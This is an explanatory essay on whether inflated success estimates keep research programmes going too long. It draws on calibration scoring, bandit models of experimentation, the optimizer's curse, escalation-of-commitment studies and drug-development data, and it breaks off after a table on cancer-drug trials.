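# Overestimated chances of success as a reason research programmes persist too long

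## Success estimates, calibration and the decision to stop

A research programme is a sustained line of work on one approach, made up of many projects or experiments. Many programmes go through years in which the approach has not yet worked, and the people who run and fund them must keep deciding whether to continue. That decision depends partly on a success estimate, which is the probability someone assigns to an approach, project or experiment reaching its stated goal. If the estimate is too high, work may continue after it should have stopped. There is disagreement about how often this happens and whether inflated estimates are to blame when it does.

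In 2013 a team at X, Alphabet's laboratory for risky technology, took up a published method for turning seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (Hannun, 2016), by the project's leader, Kathy Hannun, describes how the project ended. At the outset the team had agreed on a "kill metric", a target that would end the project if they could not meet it. Within five years, they had to be able to make the equivalent of a gallon of gasoline for $5. That would allow a pump price of $8, competitive in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. The team put half their effort into modelling costs, with help from a chemical engineer who had done the same for oil refineries. The chemistry worked, but after two years the model showed that $5 was out of reach in the time allowed.

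Nobody had shown that a cheaper method was impossible, and the team kept asking how they could know that a breakthrough was not just ahead. Hannun, who closed the project, calls stopping "almost always a decision based on probability, not certainty". She also had a reason that had little to do with the odds. The remaining problems needed specialised early-stage research, X was a poor place for it, and the money could be better spent elsewhere.

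Few teams have a target as precise as $5 a gallon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, spent several years looking for foundations for controllable AI that did not depend on the usual machine-learning methods. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Their estimate of success had fallen below the level they required, although neither was stated as a number.

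### Scoring the estimates

Estimates of a project's chance of success are easier to check when they are stated as numbers. A single result is still a poor test. A project with a 60% chance of working will fail 40% of the time, so its failure is almost no evidence about the forecast. A batch of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, 60% of the events they call 60% likely will happen.

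Forecasts can be perfectly or nearly perfectly calibrated and still be useless. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every morning in a city where it rains on half of all days. This forecaster has excellent calibration but no discrimination, which the paper calls resolution. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, regardless of whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall.

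The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Here are ten invented forecasts by someone who is good at one half of the job:

| Project | Forecast of success | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | worked | 0.0025 |
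| B | 90% | worked | 0.0100 |
| C | 85% | worked | 0.0225 |
| D | 80% | failed | 0.6400 |
| E | 75% | failed | 0.5625 |
| F | 70% | failed | 0.4900 |
| G | 65% | failed | 0.4225 |
| H | 60% | failed | 0.3600 |
| I | 55% | failed | 0.3025 |
| J | 50% | failed | 0.2500 |

The three projects that worked had the three highest forecasts, so the discrimination is perfect. But the forecasts overestimate the chance of success, averaging 72.5% when only 30% of the projects worked. Their Brier score is 0.31, which is worse than a forecaster would get by giving every project 50%, and worse than the 0.21 from giving every project the base rate of 30%. The base rate is how often comparable projects have succeeded. In practice it has to come from earlier projects, and people can disagree about which ones are comparable. Subtracting 45 points from every forecast would leave the ranking unchanged and improve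 the Brier score to 0.13.

The 45 points make no difference to a funder who only wants to pick the best three of the ten projects. But a funder deciding which projects to stop needs a stopping threshold, the success estimate below which continuing is worth less than the best alternative use of the resources. If the threshold is 40%, a funder using the inflated forecasts would continue all ten projects, including seven that should be stopped, while the lowered forecasts would lead the funder to keep only A, B and C. An expert's ability to identify the better projects is therefore weak evidence that the same expert can judge when to stop one.

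This check is seldom possible for a whole research programme, which may run for decades, yield one outcome and have too few similar programmes to compare it with. Most evidence on calibration comes from work that finishes often enough for successes to be counted, such as clinical trials, product development and single experiments. Applying that evidence to breakthroughs requires a further inference.

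### Expecting too much and being too sure

"Overconfidence" covers several errors, two of which are relevant to persistence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimation, which includes overrating one's chance of success, from overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. Researchers typically measure overprecision by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges are too narrow and contain the true value as little as half the time, according to *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues.

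Overestimating the chance of success and being too sure of an estimate can both delay the decision to stop as failures accumulate. In an invented example, three team leaders will each drop an approach when they put the chance of the next experiment working at 10%. Ana begins at 20%, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had seen one success in five experiments. After five straight failures her estimate is one in ten, and she stops. Ben overestimates the chance at 40%, as if he had seen two successes in five, and needs 15 failures to reach two in twenty. Carla begins at 20% on the same thin evidence as Ana, but is as sure of her figure as if she had seen ten successes in fifty experiments. She needs 50 failures to reach ten in a hundred. Her opening forecast was the same as Ana's, so checking only that number would not reveal her overconfidence.

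Overprecision can also lead people either to continue or to stop, whereas overestimating the odds of success pushes them only to continue. Someone who is too sure that an approach won't work will quit early, or refuse to return to it when the evidence changes.

Real data often don't show whether people are overrating their performance or their knowledge. Moore and Healy point out that roughly three quarters of studies of overestimation ask people how sure they are of a single answer, and being too sure of that answer involves both errors. A researcher's "90% likely to work" has the same defect. Asking how many of the next twenty experiments will work, and how far off that guess might be, would help to separate the two errors. This matters because they may affect behaviour differently. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, a survey-based study of independent inventors, found that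 more optimistic inventors spent more after being advised to stop, while overconfidence in their own judgement had no effect.

Overestimation can come from sensible guessing with imperfect information, without vanity or wishful thinking. In Moore and Healy's theory, people have only a noisy sense of how they did on a test, so they guess somewhere between that impression and what they had expected beforehand. On average, they therefore overestimate their scores when a test is harder than they expected and underestimate them when it is easier. The theory is about quiz scores, but a research problem that turns out harder than it looked has the same structure, and urging a team to be less hopeful would not remove the cause. Sorting people into the overconfident and the rest is also risky, because Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found only mixed evidence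 that overconfidence behaves like a stable trait.

### What counts as too long

A research programme has run too long when continuing it has a lower expected value than the best alternative, judged on what was known at the time.

The value of continuing a project depends only on its future costs and benefits. Money and time that have been spent and cannot be recovered are sunk costs, which are the same whether the work stops or not. The comparison between continuing and stopping also has to include the option to stop later. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, give the example of an oil field that would probably lose money. A cheap seismic test may still be worth paying for, because the company will drill only if the result is good. They use this idea to derive a formula for the cut-off for continuing. A project can therefore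 be worth another stage even when it would not be worth a binding commitment to finish.

The best alternative to a project can change even when the project's chance of success does not. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ended DRACO, a five-year-old project to build a nuclear rocket engine for spacecraft. Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025) quotes a senior official who said the benefits no longer justified the costs after launch prices fell steeply. That reason could apply even if the engine was as likely to work as before. Alternatives also differ between institutions, which is why Hannun could close her project and still hope that someone else would take up the problem.

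The success estimate may matter less to the decision to stop than the alternatives do. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, model a firm whose only other option is to look for a new project. In an INSEAD Knowledge article for general readers, *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, they explain that the best time to give up barely depends on the probability of success, provided it is not too high (below 50%, for example). It depends mainly on how fast new projects turn up and how quickly the firm usually finishes one. If real programmes worked this way, overrating a long shot would do less harm than expected. But the firm in the model has no reliable sign of how close it is to finishing, whereas Hannun's team had a cost estimate they could watch month by month.

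"What was known at the time" means the odds that the available evidence supported, which may differ from the odds the team believed in. If the team's beliefs were the standard, no programme led by a sincere optimist could ever count as having run too long. Overestimation does damage when the evidence puts the odds below the threshold for continuing but the team believes they are above it. If the threshold is 20%, the evidence supports 10% and the team believes 30%, the team continues when it should stop. If the evidence supports 40% and the team believes 60%, an error of the same size doesn't change the decision, because the work should continue anyway.

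The evidence for stopping a research programme rarely becomes sufficient all at once. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They had tested whether the technique helped to detect harmful requests of a kind not seen in training, and a much simpler method did better. They found this disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. Other groups had meanwhile published negative results on other tasks, and the team gave the work lower priority because of the combined evidence. They did not rule the technique out because, as they put it, fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes the team's shift to work that they could test against concrete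 tasks on current models.

### Why failure is not proof

X later ran another long shot, described in *Worth a Shot* (Forkin, 2025). A handful of people revisited an abandoned approach to nuclear fusion, which sends a huge pulse of current through a hair-thin wire of frozen hydrogen. In a few experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, the resulting plasma had stayed stable for longer than theory predicted, and nobody knew why. The team knew that the data behind the idea were limited, but also that success would be enormously valuable and that modern instruments made the test cheap. After roughly 800 experiments, they concluded that the plasma could not hold together for long enough, and they stopped. Although the approach failed, nothing in this account indicates that they should have stopped halfway through.

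People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The same decision, with the same odds, got an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias, even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

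Outcomes can still be fair evidence, as Baron and Hershey allow, when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, or when there is a run of similar decisions. If a funder backs thirty unrelated approaches at a claimed 20% each and all of them fail, that is strong evidence against the claim, whereas a single failure would not be. At a true 20%, the chance of thirty failures in a row is about one in 800.

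Favourable judgements made in hindsight call for the same caution. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the organisation's 2020–2021 research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee may well be right, but without an estimate recorded at the time or a set of comparable efforts, that judgement is as hard to check as the claim that the push was a mistake.

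Even when a programme spends past the sensible point, the overspending does not show who made a mistake or what it was. Escalation of commitment is continuing or adding resources to a course of action after evidence that it should be dropped, and it is usually explained as a string of bad decisions. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a simulation that produced this pattern without any decision error, with investment continuing past the point where benefits equal costs.

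One view is that research programmes persist too long mainly because researchers and funders believe the odds of success are above the stopping threshold when the evidence puts them below it. Another view mainly blames sunk costs, careers and funding arrangements, which can keep work going even when the people doing it know the odds are poor. Others argue that much of this persistence is reasonable, because a valuable enough result, together with the freedom to stop later, can justify years of work that is unlikely to succeed.

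## The view that overestimated odds keep failing research going

On this view, most research programmes that run too long do so because people honestly overestimate the chances of success. Researchers and funders try to stop at the right moment, but their first estimate is too high and they lower it too slowly after failures. They need not be protecting a career or hoping to win back lost money. The view can therefore account for people who persist at their own expense with no employer to please, such as the optimistic inventors who kept spending after an adviser told them to quit.

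An overestimate matters only if it is large enough to outlast the failures that follow it. An economic model gives a rough idea of how large it must be.

### What years of silence should do to the estimate

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a choice between the two arms of an imaginary slot machine, or "bandit". The safe arm pays a known amount every year. The risky arm is either good or bad, and the player doesn't know which. A good arm pays out at random times, λ times a year on average, while a bad arm never pays. Applied to research, the risky arm is an approach that may or may not be able to work, each payout is a breakthrough, and the safe arm is the best alternative use of the people and money. A single breakthrough proves that the approach works, but until one comes, a good approach and a hopeless one look the same because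 both produce nothing.

That silence still counts against the approach. A good approach stays silent for t years with probability e^(−λt), which shrinks as the years pass, while a hopeless one stays silent for certain. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the team should multiply the odds that the approach is good by the ratio of these two probabilities. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9.) This gives:

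odds after t silent years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

The log odds that an approach is good fall by λ for every year without a breakthrough, however confident the team was at the start. Suppose λ is 0.2, so that a good approach produces a breakthrough every five years on average. Each year without one then cuts the odds by about 18%. A team that starts out 40% confident in its approach should be 20% confident after five such years and 8% confident after ten.

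How low the estimate should go before the team stops depends on what else the team could be doing. An earlier version of the paper, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), derives the threshold for a lone decision-maker:

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r/λ

Here p* is the stopping threshold, s is the safe alternative's yearly payoff, and g is a good approach's average yearly payoff, which is λ times the average value of one breakthrough. The discount rate is r, so at r = 0.05 a payoff next year is worth about 5% less than the same payoff today. The ratio μ is small when breakthroughs come quickly relative to the discount rate.

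The formula is easier to read when the threshold is in odds:

p*/(1 − p*) = s/(g − s) × r/(r + λ)

The fraction s/(g − s) gives the odds at which the risky approach would pay, on average, as much per year as the safe one. A team that cared only about this year's payoff would abandon the risky approach at those odds. The fraction r/(r + λ) lowers the odds needed to continue, because another year's work may reveal that the approach is good, and the team would then benefit for a long time. It quantifies the point Roberts and Weitzman made with their oil field, that a poor prospect can be worth one more test.

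In an invented example with λ = 0.2, r = 0.05, s = 1 and g = 5, the two fractions are 1/4 and 1/5. The threshold odds are therefore 1 to 20, or about 4.8%. Without the value of learning, the threshold would have been 20%. The time a team should spend before stopping is:

years to stopping = ln[odds(p₀) / odds(p*)] / λ

where p₀ is the estimate at the start. If the evidence supports a starting estimate of 10%, the odds begin at 2.2 times the threshold odds, and the team should stop after about 4 years. If the team believes 40%, the odds begin at 13 times the threshold, and it stops after about 13 years.

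If 10% was the right initial estimate, the nine extra years raise the chance of a breakthrough only from 5.5% to 9.25%. By the time the optimistic team's estimate of success has fallen to 4.8%, the threshold at which it stops, the evidence supports only 0.8%. Even allowing for the value of a late breakthrough, continuing from year 4 to year 13 loses the equivalent of about three and a half years of the safe alternative's output.

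The length of the delay doesn't depend on the threshold, provided the approach was worth starting. The delay equals the logarithm of the factor by which the team inflates the odds, divided by λ. A team that puts an approach's chances at 40% when the evidence supports 10% inflates the odds sixfold, so the delay is ln(6)/0.2, or about nine years. If good approaches produced a breakthrough only once every 20 years on average, the same mistake would cause a delay of 36 years. The view is therefore most plausible for slow programmes aimed at breakthroughs, where hardly anyone can check the estimates against a record of results.

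In the model, overestimating the odds at the start can only delay the end of a failing programme. Unless the team is completely certain of success, a long enough period without results will bring its estimate below the threshold.

### Other mistakes about the odds

People can also misjudge how much evidence a lack of breakthroughs provides, how quickly breakthroughs should come, or how much a success would be worth. The table shows the effect of each mistake in the invented example.

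| What the team believes | Its stopping threshold | Silent years before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at the start, everything else correct | 4.8% | 4.0 |
| 40% at the start | 4.8% | 13.0 |
| 10% at the start, silence given half its proper weight | 4.8% | 8.0 |
| 40% at the start, silence given half its proper weight | 4.8% | 25.9 |
| 10% at the start, λ is 0.4, g is still 5 | 2.7% | 3.5 |
| 10% at the start, λ is 0.4, g rises to 10 | 1.2% | 5.5 |
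| 10% at the start, λ is 0.2, g is 10 | 2.2% | 8.0 |

If a team gives a lack of results half its proper weight, its log odds of success fall by 0.1 a year instead of 0.2, so every stopping time doubles. A team that also starts with odds that are too high keeps going for 26 years when it should have stopped after four.

Researchers can make this mistake by taking comfort from the lack of a refutation. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, describe a version of the model in which a bad approach can also produce breakdowns, which arrive at random and show that it is bad. In each year without a breakthrough or a breakdown, the log odds that the approach is good fall by the rate of breakthroughs minus the rate of breakdowns, so they rise if breakdowns are more frequent. Someone who expects a hopeless approach to break down about once a decade should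 give such a year half the weight it has in the example. But many hopeless approaches keep failing to produce results without being refuted, and in those cases the lack of a refutation means little.

Expecting breakthroughs too soon can make a team stop earlier or later. A team that thinks λ is 0.4 when it is really 0.2 reads each year without a breakthrough as stronger evidence of failure, which makes it stop sooner. It also thinks it is learning quickly, which lowers its threshold and makes it stop later. If it starts at 10% and has the right value for g, it stops after about 3.5 years. If it thinks breakthroughs are twice as frequent and each is worth as much as before, g doubles too, and it stops after about 5.5 years. For a team that starts at 40%, the same mistake shortens the work from 13 years to 8 with the right g, or 10 with the doubled g. People who expect success soon can give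 up earlier than people who only expect it eventually, so a team that is "too optimistic" won't necessarily stay too long.

Overrating what a success would be worth has a more predictable effect. In the example, doubling g alone doubles the time from 4 years to 8. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of optimism as a form of grit, the capacity to persevere through setbacks. In its model, an agent divides T years between a stable option that pays 1 a year and an ambitious one that pays nothing until some unknown date, after which its yearly payoff grows steadily at a rate the agent has to guess. The agent wants the largest possible share of what it could have earned with hindsight, whenever the payoff begins. If it guesses a growth rate of α̃, it should wait T − √(2T/α̃) years before giving up. Over a 40-year career with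 a true growth rate of 0.2, someone who guesses correctly waits 20 years, someone who guesses 0.8 waits 30, and someone who guesses 0.05 never starts.

Whether the optimist benefits depends on when the payoff begins. If it begins before year 20, she does as well as the person who guessed correctly. If it begins between year 20 and about year 26, she does better, because he has already left. If it begins later than that, it comes too late to make up for the years she gave up. If it hasn't begun by year 30, she ends with 10 units, against 20 for the person who guessed correctly and 40 for the person who never tried. Persisting longer because of an inflated belief therefore isn't always a loss, but on average the belief does more harm than good if payoffs tend to come late or never.

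Blum and colleagues take their idea of grit from the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul, who argue that grit can be rational. On their account, the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable estimate of the chances of success, and a gritty person needs more discouraging evidence before lowering hers. This is a problem for the view that overestimates keep failing research going. If the evidence on a new approach permits any estimate from 5% to 30%, a team that estimates 30% has made no mistake that anyone could have pointed out at the time, even though it will work on the approach for many years longer than a team that estimates 5%. The view is strongest where enough comparable projects exist to narrow that range.

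Excessive certainty, by contrast, can shorten the work. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2013), in *How Do Judgmental Overconfidence and Overoptimism Shape Innovative Activity?*, model someone who can either stay with the best known strategy or keep trying new ones. Optimism about the average profit from new strategies leads to too much exploration, while excessive certainty, meaning underestimating how widely those profits vary, leads to too little because an exceptionally good result seems less likely. Their laboratory data supported the effect of excessive certainty more clearly than that of optimism. Excessive certainty can also prolong the work, as it did for Carla in the earlier example, so the view has to rest mainly on estimates that are too high.

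### Why the first estimate is too high

In a 2019 conference abstract, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed to "massive miscalibration" in the probability of success that investigators assign to their experiments. *The Psychology of Scientific Overconfidence* suggests three likely causes. In an invented example, a researcher tests whether adding a donor's name to a charity appeal raises donations by showing half of the participants the appeal with the name and half the appeal without it. First, she sees both versions, so the difference is obvious to her, but each participant sees only one and may not notice the name. Second, her hypothesis is almost certainly right about the direction of the effect, which makes her confident even though the effect is probably weak. Third, she has a poor sense of how weak it is compared with all the other reasons why donations vary, an error that Kahneman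 calls "noise-neglect".

If the name raises donations by a fifth of a standard deviation, and 50 people read each version, the experiment has about a 17% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The researcher can be certain of her hypothesis, and right, and still badly overestimate the chance that her experiment will work. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found that professionals predicted experimental results no better than simple rules such as "interventions have no effect", which supports the point about poor intuitions.

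Kahneman was writing about single experiments in psychology, and his point about seeing both versions applies only to studies of people. But researchers in other fields can also be right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its size. The chemistry in Hannun's seawater project worked, for example, but the process was too expensive. A team with good evidence for a mechanism can easily mistake it for good evidence that the approach built on it will reach its goal.

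People also tend to ignore base rates. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision-makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They forecast from the details of their own plan, instead of asking how similar plans turned out. Kahneman calls these the inside view and the outside view. He had taken the inside view himself, on a team that expected to finish writing a textbook in about two years. That forecast looked hopeless when a colleague compared the team with others he knew of. Kahneman writes in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view turned out to be accurate, but that this was surely a fluke. He argues more modestly that a well-chosen set of comparable projects will show roughly where the answer lies.

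The bandit model gives a rough estimate of how much this neglect can prolong research. Suppose one in seven comparable approaches has worked, so the odds are 1 to 6, but a team starts from even odds because it sees its own approach as a special case. It has inflated the odds sixfold, the same mistake as believing the chance of success is 40% when the evidence supports 10%. With λ at 0.2, the team would persist nine years longer.

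Kahneman and Lovallo also describe an opposite error, in which people are too cautious about risk because they treat each decision in isolation and overlook how gains and losses average out over many decisions. A funder who makes both mistakes will overestimate an approach's odds and also demand better odds than it should. The errors may partly cancel, so evidence of optimistic forecasts isn't enough to show that funders support the wrong projects.

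### Selection among estimates

Overestimation would be common even if nobody were biased. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone evaluates several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because options whose estimates are too high are more likely to be picked.

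Suppose a funder is considering ten approaches, each with a true 20% chance of working. The reviewers' estimates are noisy but unbiased, so each approach is equally likely to receive an estimate of 10%, 20% or 30%. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten receives 30%, and the funder backs one of those. The funder then believes the approach has a 30% chance of working, when its true chance is 20%. In the bandit example, where λ is 0.2, this error would add about 2.7 years to the work.

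That is well short of nine years, but the noise in this example was mild. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), when the options are equally good, the expected overestimate is the typical size of the errors multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of options. For normally distributed errors, the factor is 0.85 for three options, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. Selection among ten options would inflate the odds sixfold on its own only if reviewers were typically wrong about the odds by a factor of about three. That would be a large error for a late-stage drug trial, where there are plenty of past cases, but it seems entirely possible for an untested route to a breakthrough.

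The effect is smaller when some options really are better than others, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler's original paper suggested, because their simulation contained an error. According to their 2007 correction, an evaluator choosing among three options whose true values are one standard error apart picks the best one 73% of the time and should still expect to be disappointed by 0.54 standard errors. The original paper reported 0.22.

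Selection also favours people who overestimate their chances. If some proposals have unusually hopeful champions, one of those proposals is likely to win. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", in which the bidder who most overrates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* reports that in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the companies, and an auction selects for overestimates more strongly than a grant round does.

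*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that overvaluation also arises without a contest, when someone accepts any option whose estimated value exceeds a fixed threshold. Many funding decisions work this way, including decisions to renew a programme. A funder who renews a programme only when its latest estimate is above the stopping threshold will tend to keep programmes whose latest estimates were too high.

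Picking the option that looks best can still be the right decision even though its estimate is too optimistic, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that shares Smith and Winkler's title. He analyses plans with several stages, where the decision-maker will choose the better-looking option at each stage. Adding up the estimates for those choices overstates the value of the whole plan. A research programme has this structure if researchers plan to try several variants and pursue the most promising. The inflated estimate does no harm if the funder only wants to know which programme to start, but it does harm when someone later compares it with a fixed threshold to decide whether to stop.

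Knowing statistics doesn't seem to protect people from the error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched a decade of the journal *Management Science* for papers that used data to design better decision rules. Of the 55 papers they sampled, 53 assessed the benefits with a method open to the winner's curse.

Selection misleads only people who take the estimates at face value. Someone who adjusted each noisy estimate towards the base rate by the right amount would not be disappointed on average. In the funder's case, where all ten approaches have a true chance of 20%, this means setting every estimate to 20%. Selection and the neglect of base rates are therefore closely connected, and a team that treats its own approach as unique has no base rate to adjust its estimate towards.

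Entrepreneurs, like researchers, seem to start too many ventures and stay in them too long. Scholars usually blame bias, but *The Impact of Learning and Overconfidence on Entrepreneurial Entry and Exit* offers a rival explanation for some of this behaviour. It presents a computer model in which entrepreneurs keep learning about their prospects and use what they learn to decide when to enter and leave. Its results suggest that perfectly rational entrepreneurs may look overconfident to outsiders. An observer who sees only late exits therefore can't tell whether overconfidence caused them, and would need to know what estimates people held at the time to support the view that overestimates are to blame.

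### How an overestimate survives failure

In the bandit model, a continued lack of success eventually corrects any overestimate short of certainty, so a failing programme can continue indefinitely only if something stops the correction. Kahneman predicts in his abstract that researchers will resist negative evidence, and he put it more bluntly in a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, saying, "People don't change their minds." But wrong beliefs can also survive in people who are willing to change them.

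Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, analyses a person who acts on one theory while considering a rival, and who switches if the rival explains the results sufficiently better. Some wrong theories can survive against every possible rival, including the true one. In one application, a worker overrates her own ability and is unsure of her teammate's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output equals the sum of her effort and ability, multiplied by her teammate's ability. Her effort is 2, her ability is 1 and her teammate's ability is 3, so output is 9. She believes her own ability is 2.5, and concludes that her teammate's must be 2. Her theory then predicts exactly 9, so the true theory can't fit the results any better.

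Ba's other application is closer to a research programme. An investor repeatedly chooses between a safe asset and several risky ones, whose returns depend partly on the state of the market and partly on each asset's own qualities. If she is slightly too optimistic about the market, she can stay that way forever, because she can blame disappointing returns on the particular assets she bought. A research programme also consists of many separate projects, and each failure can be blamed on details such as a badly chosen dose or an unreliable instrument. Researchers can keep believing in the overall approach as long as these explanations are plausible. Ba notes that the same framework could describe a drug company that has a mistaken idea of a drug's potential and must choose between development plans.

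The result's limits weaken its support for the view. Extreme optimism doesn't last, because no believable fault in the assets could explain returns so far below what the investor expected. Even for beliefs that can last, the result guarantees only a chance that they will, and only if the person is fairly settled in them from the start. Extreme pessimism lasts more easily, because the pessimist buys only the safe asset and never sees the returns that would prove her wrong. If research works the same way, the most durable mistakes will be about approaches that people wrongly abandoned. A person can also keep a belief after leaving the project it was about. A scientist who blames her laboratory for her poor results may stay confident in her own ability and move to another laboratory.

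An organisation can keep an inflated estimate even if all its members revise theirs correctly. Groups in the basic bandit model tend to experiment too little, though, because Keller and colleagues found that players who can watch each other's results leave some of the experimenting to the others. In *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, Gieczewski and Kosterina (2023) change the model by letting people join and leave. The members start with different estimates of the chance that a risky policy will work, the member with the middle estimate decides whether to continue, and anyone who loses faith can leave for a job elsewhere. Failure makes everyone more pessimistic, but it also drives out the biggest doubters, who then have no say in whether to stop.

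In the earlier example, suppose members could earn 0.8 a year elsewhere. Since a good approach pays 5, they stay only while they think the approach has at least a 16% chance of being good. If their starting estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only those who started above 91% remain after 20 years without a success. The middle estimate among the remaining members never falls below about 28%. A member with that estimate expects carrying on to pay about 1.4 a year, compared with 1 from the safe policy, so the organisation never stops. Gieczewski and Kosterina show that this can happen even if starting estimates aren't evenly spread. With these numbers, any distribution that covers the whole range is enough if members could earn elsewhere more than about 61% of what the safe policy would pay them.

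Gieczewski and Kosterina offer Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, as an extreme example. Over ten years, it repeatedly hired impressive people who became disillusioned and left, while those who saw its founder as a visionary stayed. The board once came close to removing her, but too many doubters had already left for the rest to form a majority. They also mention the biotechnology company Moderna. A journalist wrote in 2016 that, despite setbacks and departures, its remaining staff were almost in awe of its promise. Moderna went on to develop one of the main COVID-19 vaccines, so a workforce of believers is poor evidence that a programme has run too long. The model predicts endless persistence only where current members are in charge. In a publicly traded company, the remaining optimists would eventually be too few to hold all the shares, and pessimists could buy control.

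Kahneman's textbook team doesn't fit any of these explanations neatly. Its members didn't need years of failures to learn the base rate, because Seymour had just told them. They carried on anyway. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman calls this "irrational perseverance" and writes that "we gave up rationality rather than give up the enterprise". Perhaps they never believed that the comparison applied to them, in which case an overestimate kept the project going. But if they did believe it, they needed something other than a better estimate to stop them.

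## The view that sunk costs, careers and funding matter more

People may judge a failing research programme's odds correctly but continue at odds that should make them stop. Stopping could mean losing their jobs or admitting that years of work came to nothing. If these are the main reasons people persist, a more accurate forecast will change little. Kahneman's textbook team may be an example.

### Responsibility for the first choice

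In the psychologist Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, business students played a manager who puts a company's research money into one of its divisions, learns how that division has done, and decides how much more to give it. Some students made the first choice themselves, while others inherited it. As Guenzel and Liu (2024) summarise in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, people were more committed to a project they had chosen themselves, and bad news strengthened that commitment.

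Making the choice gave the students no new information about the project, so it gave them no reason to be more hopeful. It might still have made them more hopeful, because people usually choose the option they think is better and may keep thinking so.

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had inconsistent results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry on his paper in a database of replications, lists one attempt with mixed results and one that failed. The failed attempt was *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), whose 365 participants showed no escalation and "simply invested more in more promising projects", as people would if they were following their estimates. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support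 for Staw. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had been responsible for the investment and the news came with a financial loss.

A simpler experiment leaves less room for optimism as an explanation. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for one that was better whatever their attitude to risk. Even so, 23% kept the lottery they had earned. The general tendency to overvalue one's possessions explained only about a third of the effect. Some people may not have seen that the other lottery was better, since their capacity for reflective thinking helped to predict their choices. A lottery also involves no colleagues, careers or years of work,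 so the case for this view depends more on what companies do with real projects.

### Companies with one drug

Each time a clinical trial ends, a drug company has to decide whether to continue developing the drug. Phase I trials mainly test a drug's safety, usually in fewer than 30 people. Phase II trials test safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred, and Phase III trials may involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. They compared established companies with early-stage ones, which typically had nothing on the market and one or two drugs in development. Because they lacked figures on drug sales, they counted a company as early-stage if its total annual revenue was $30 million or less.

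| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

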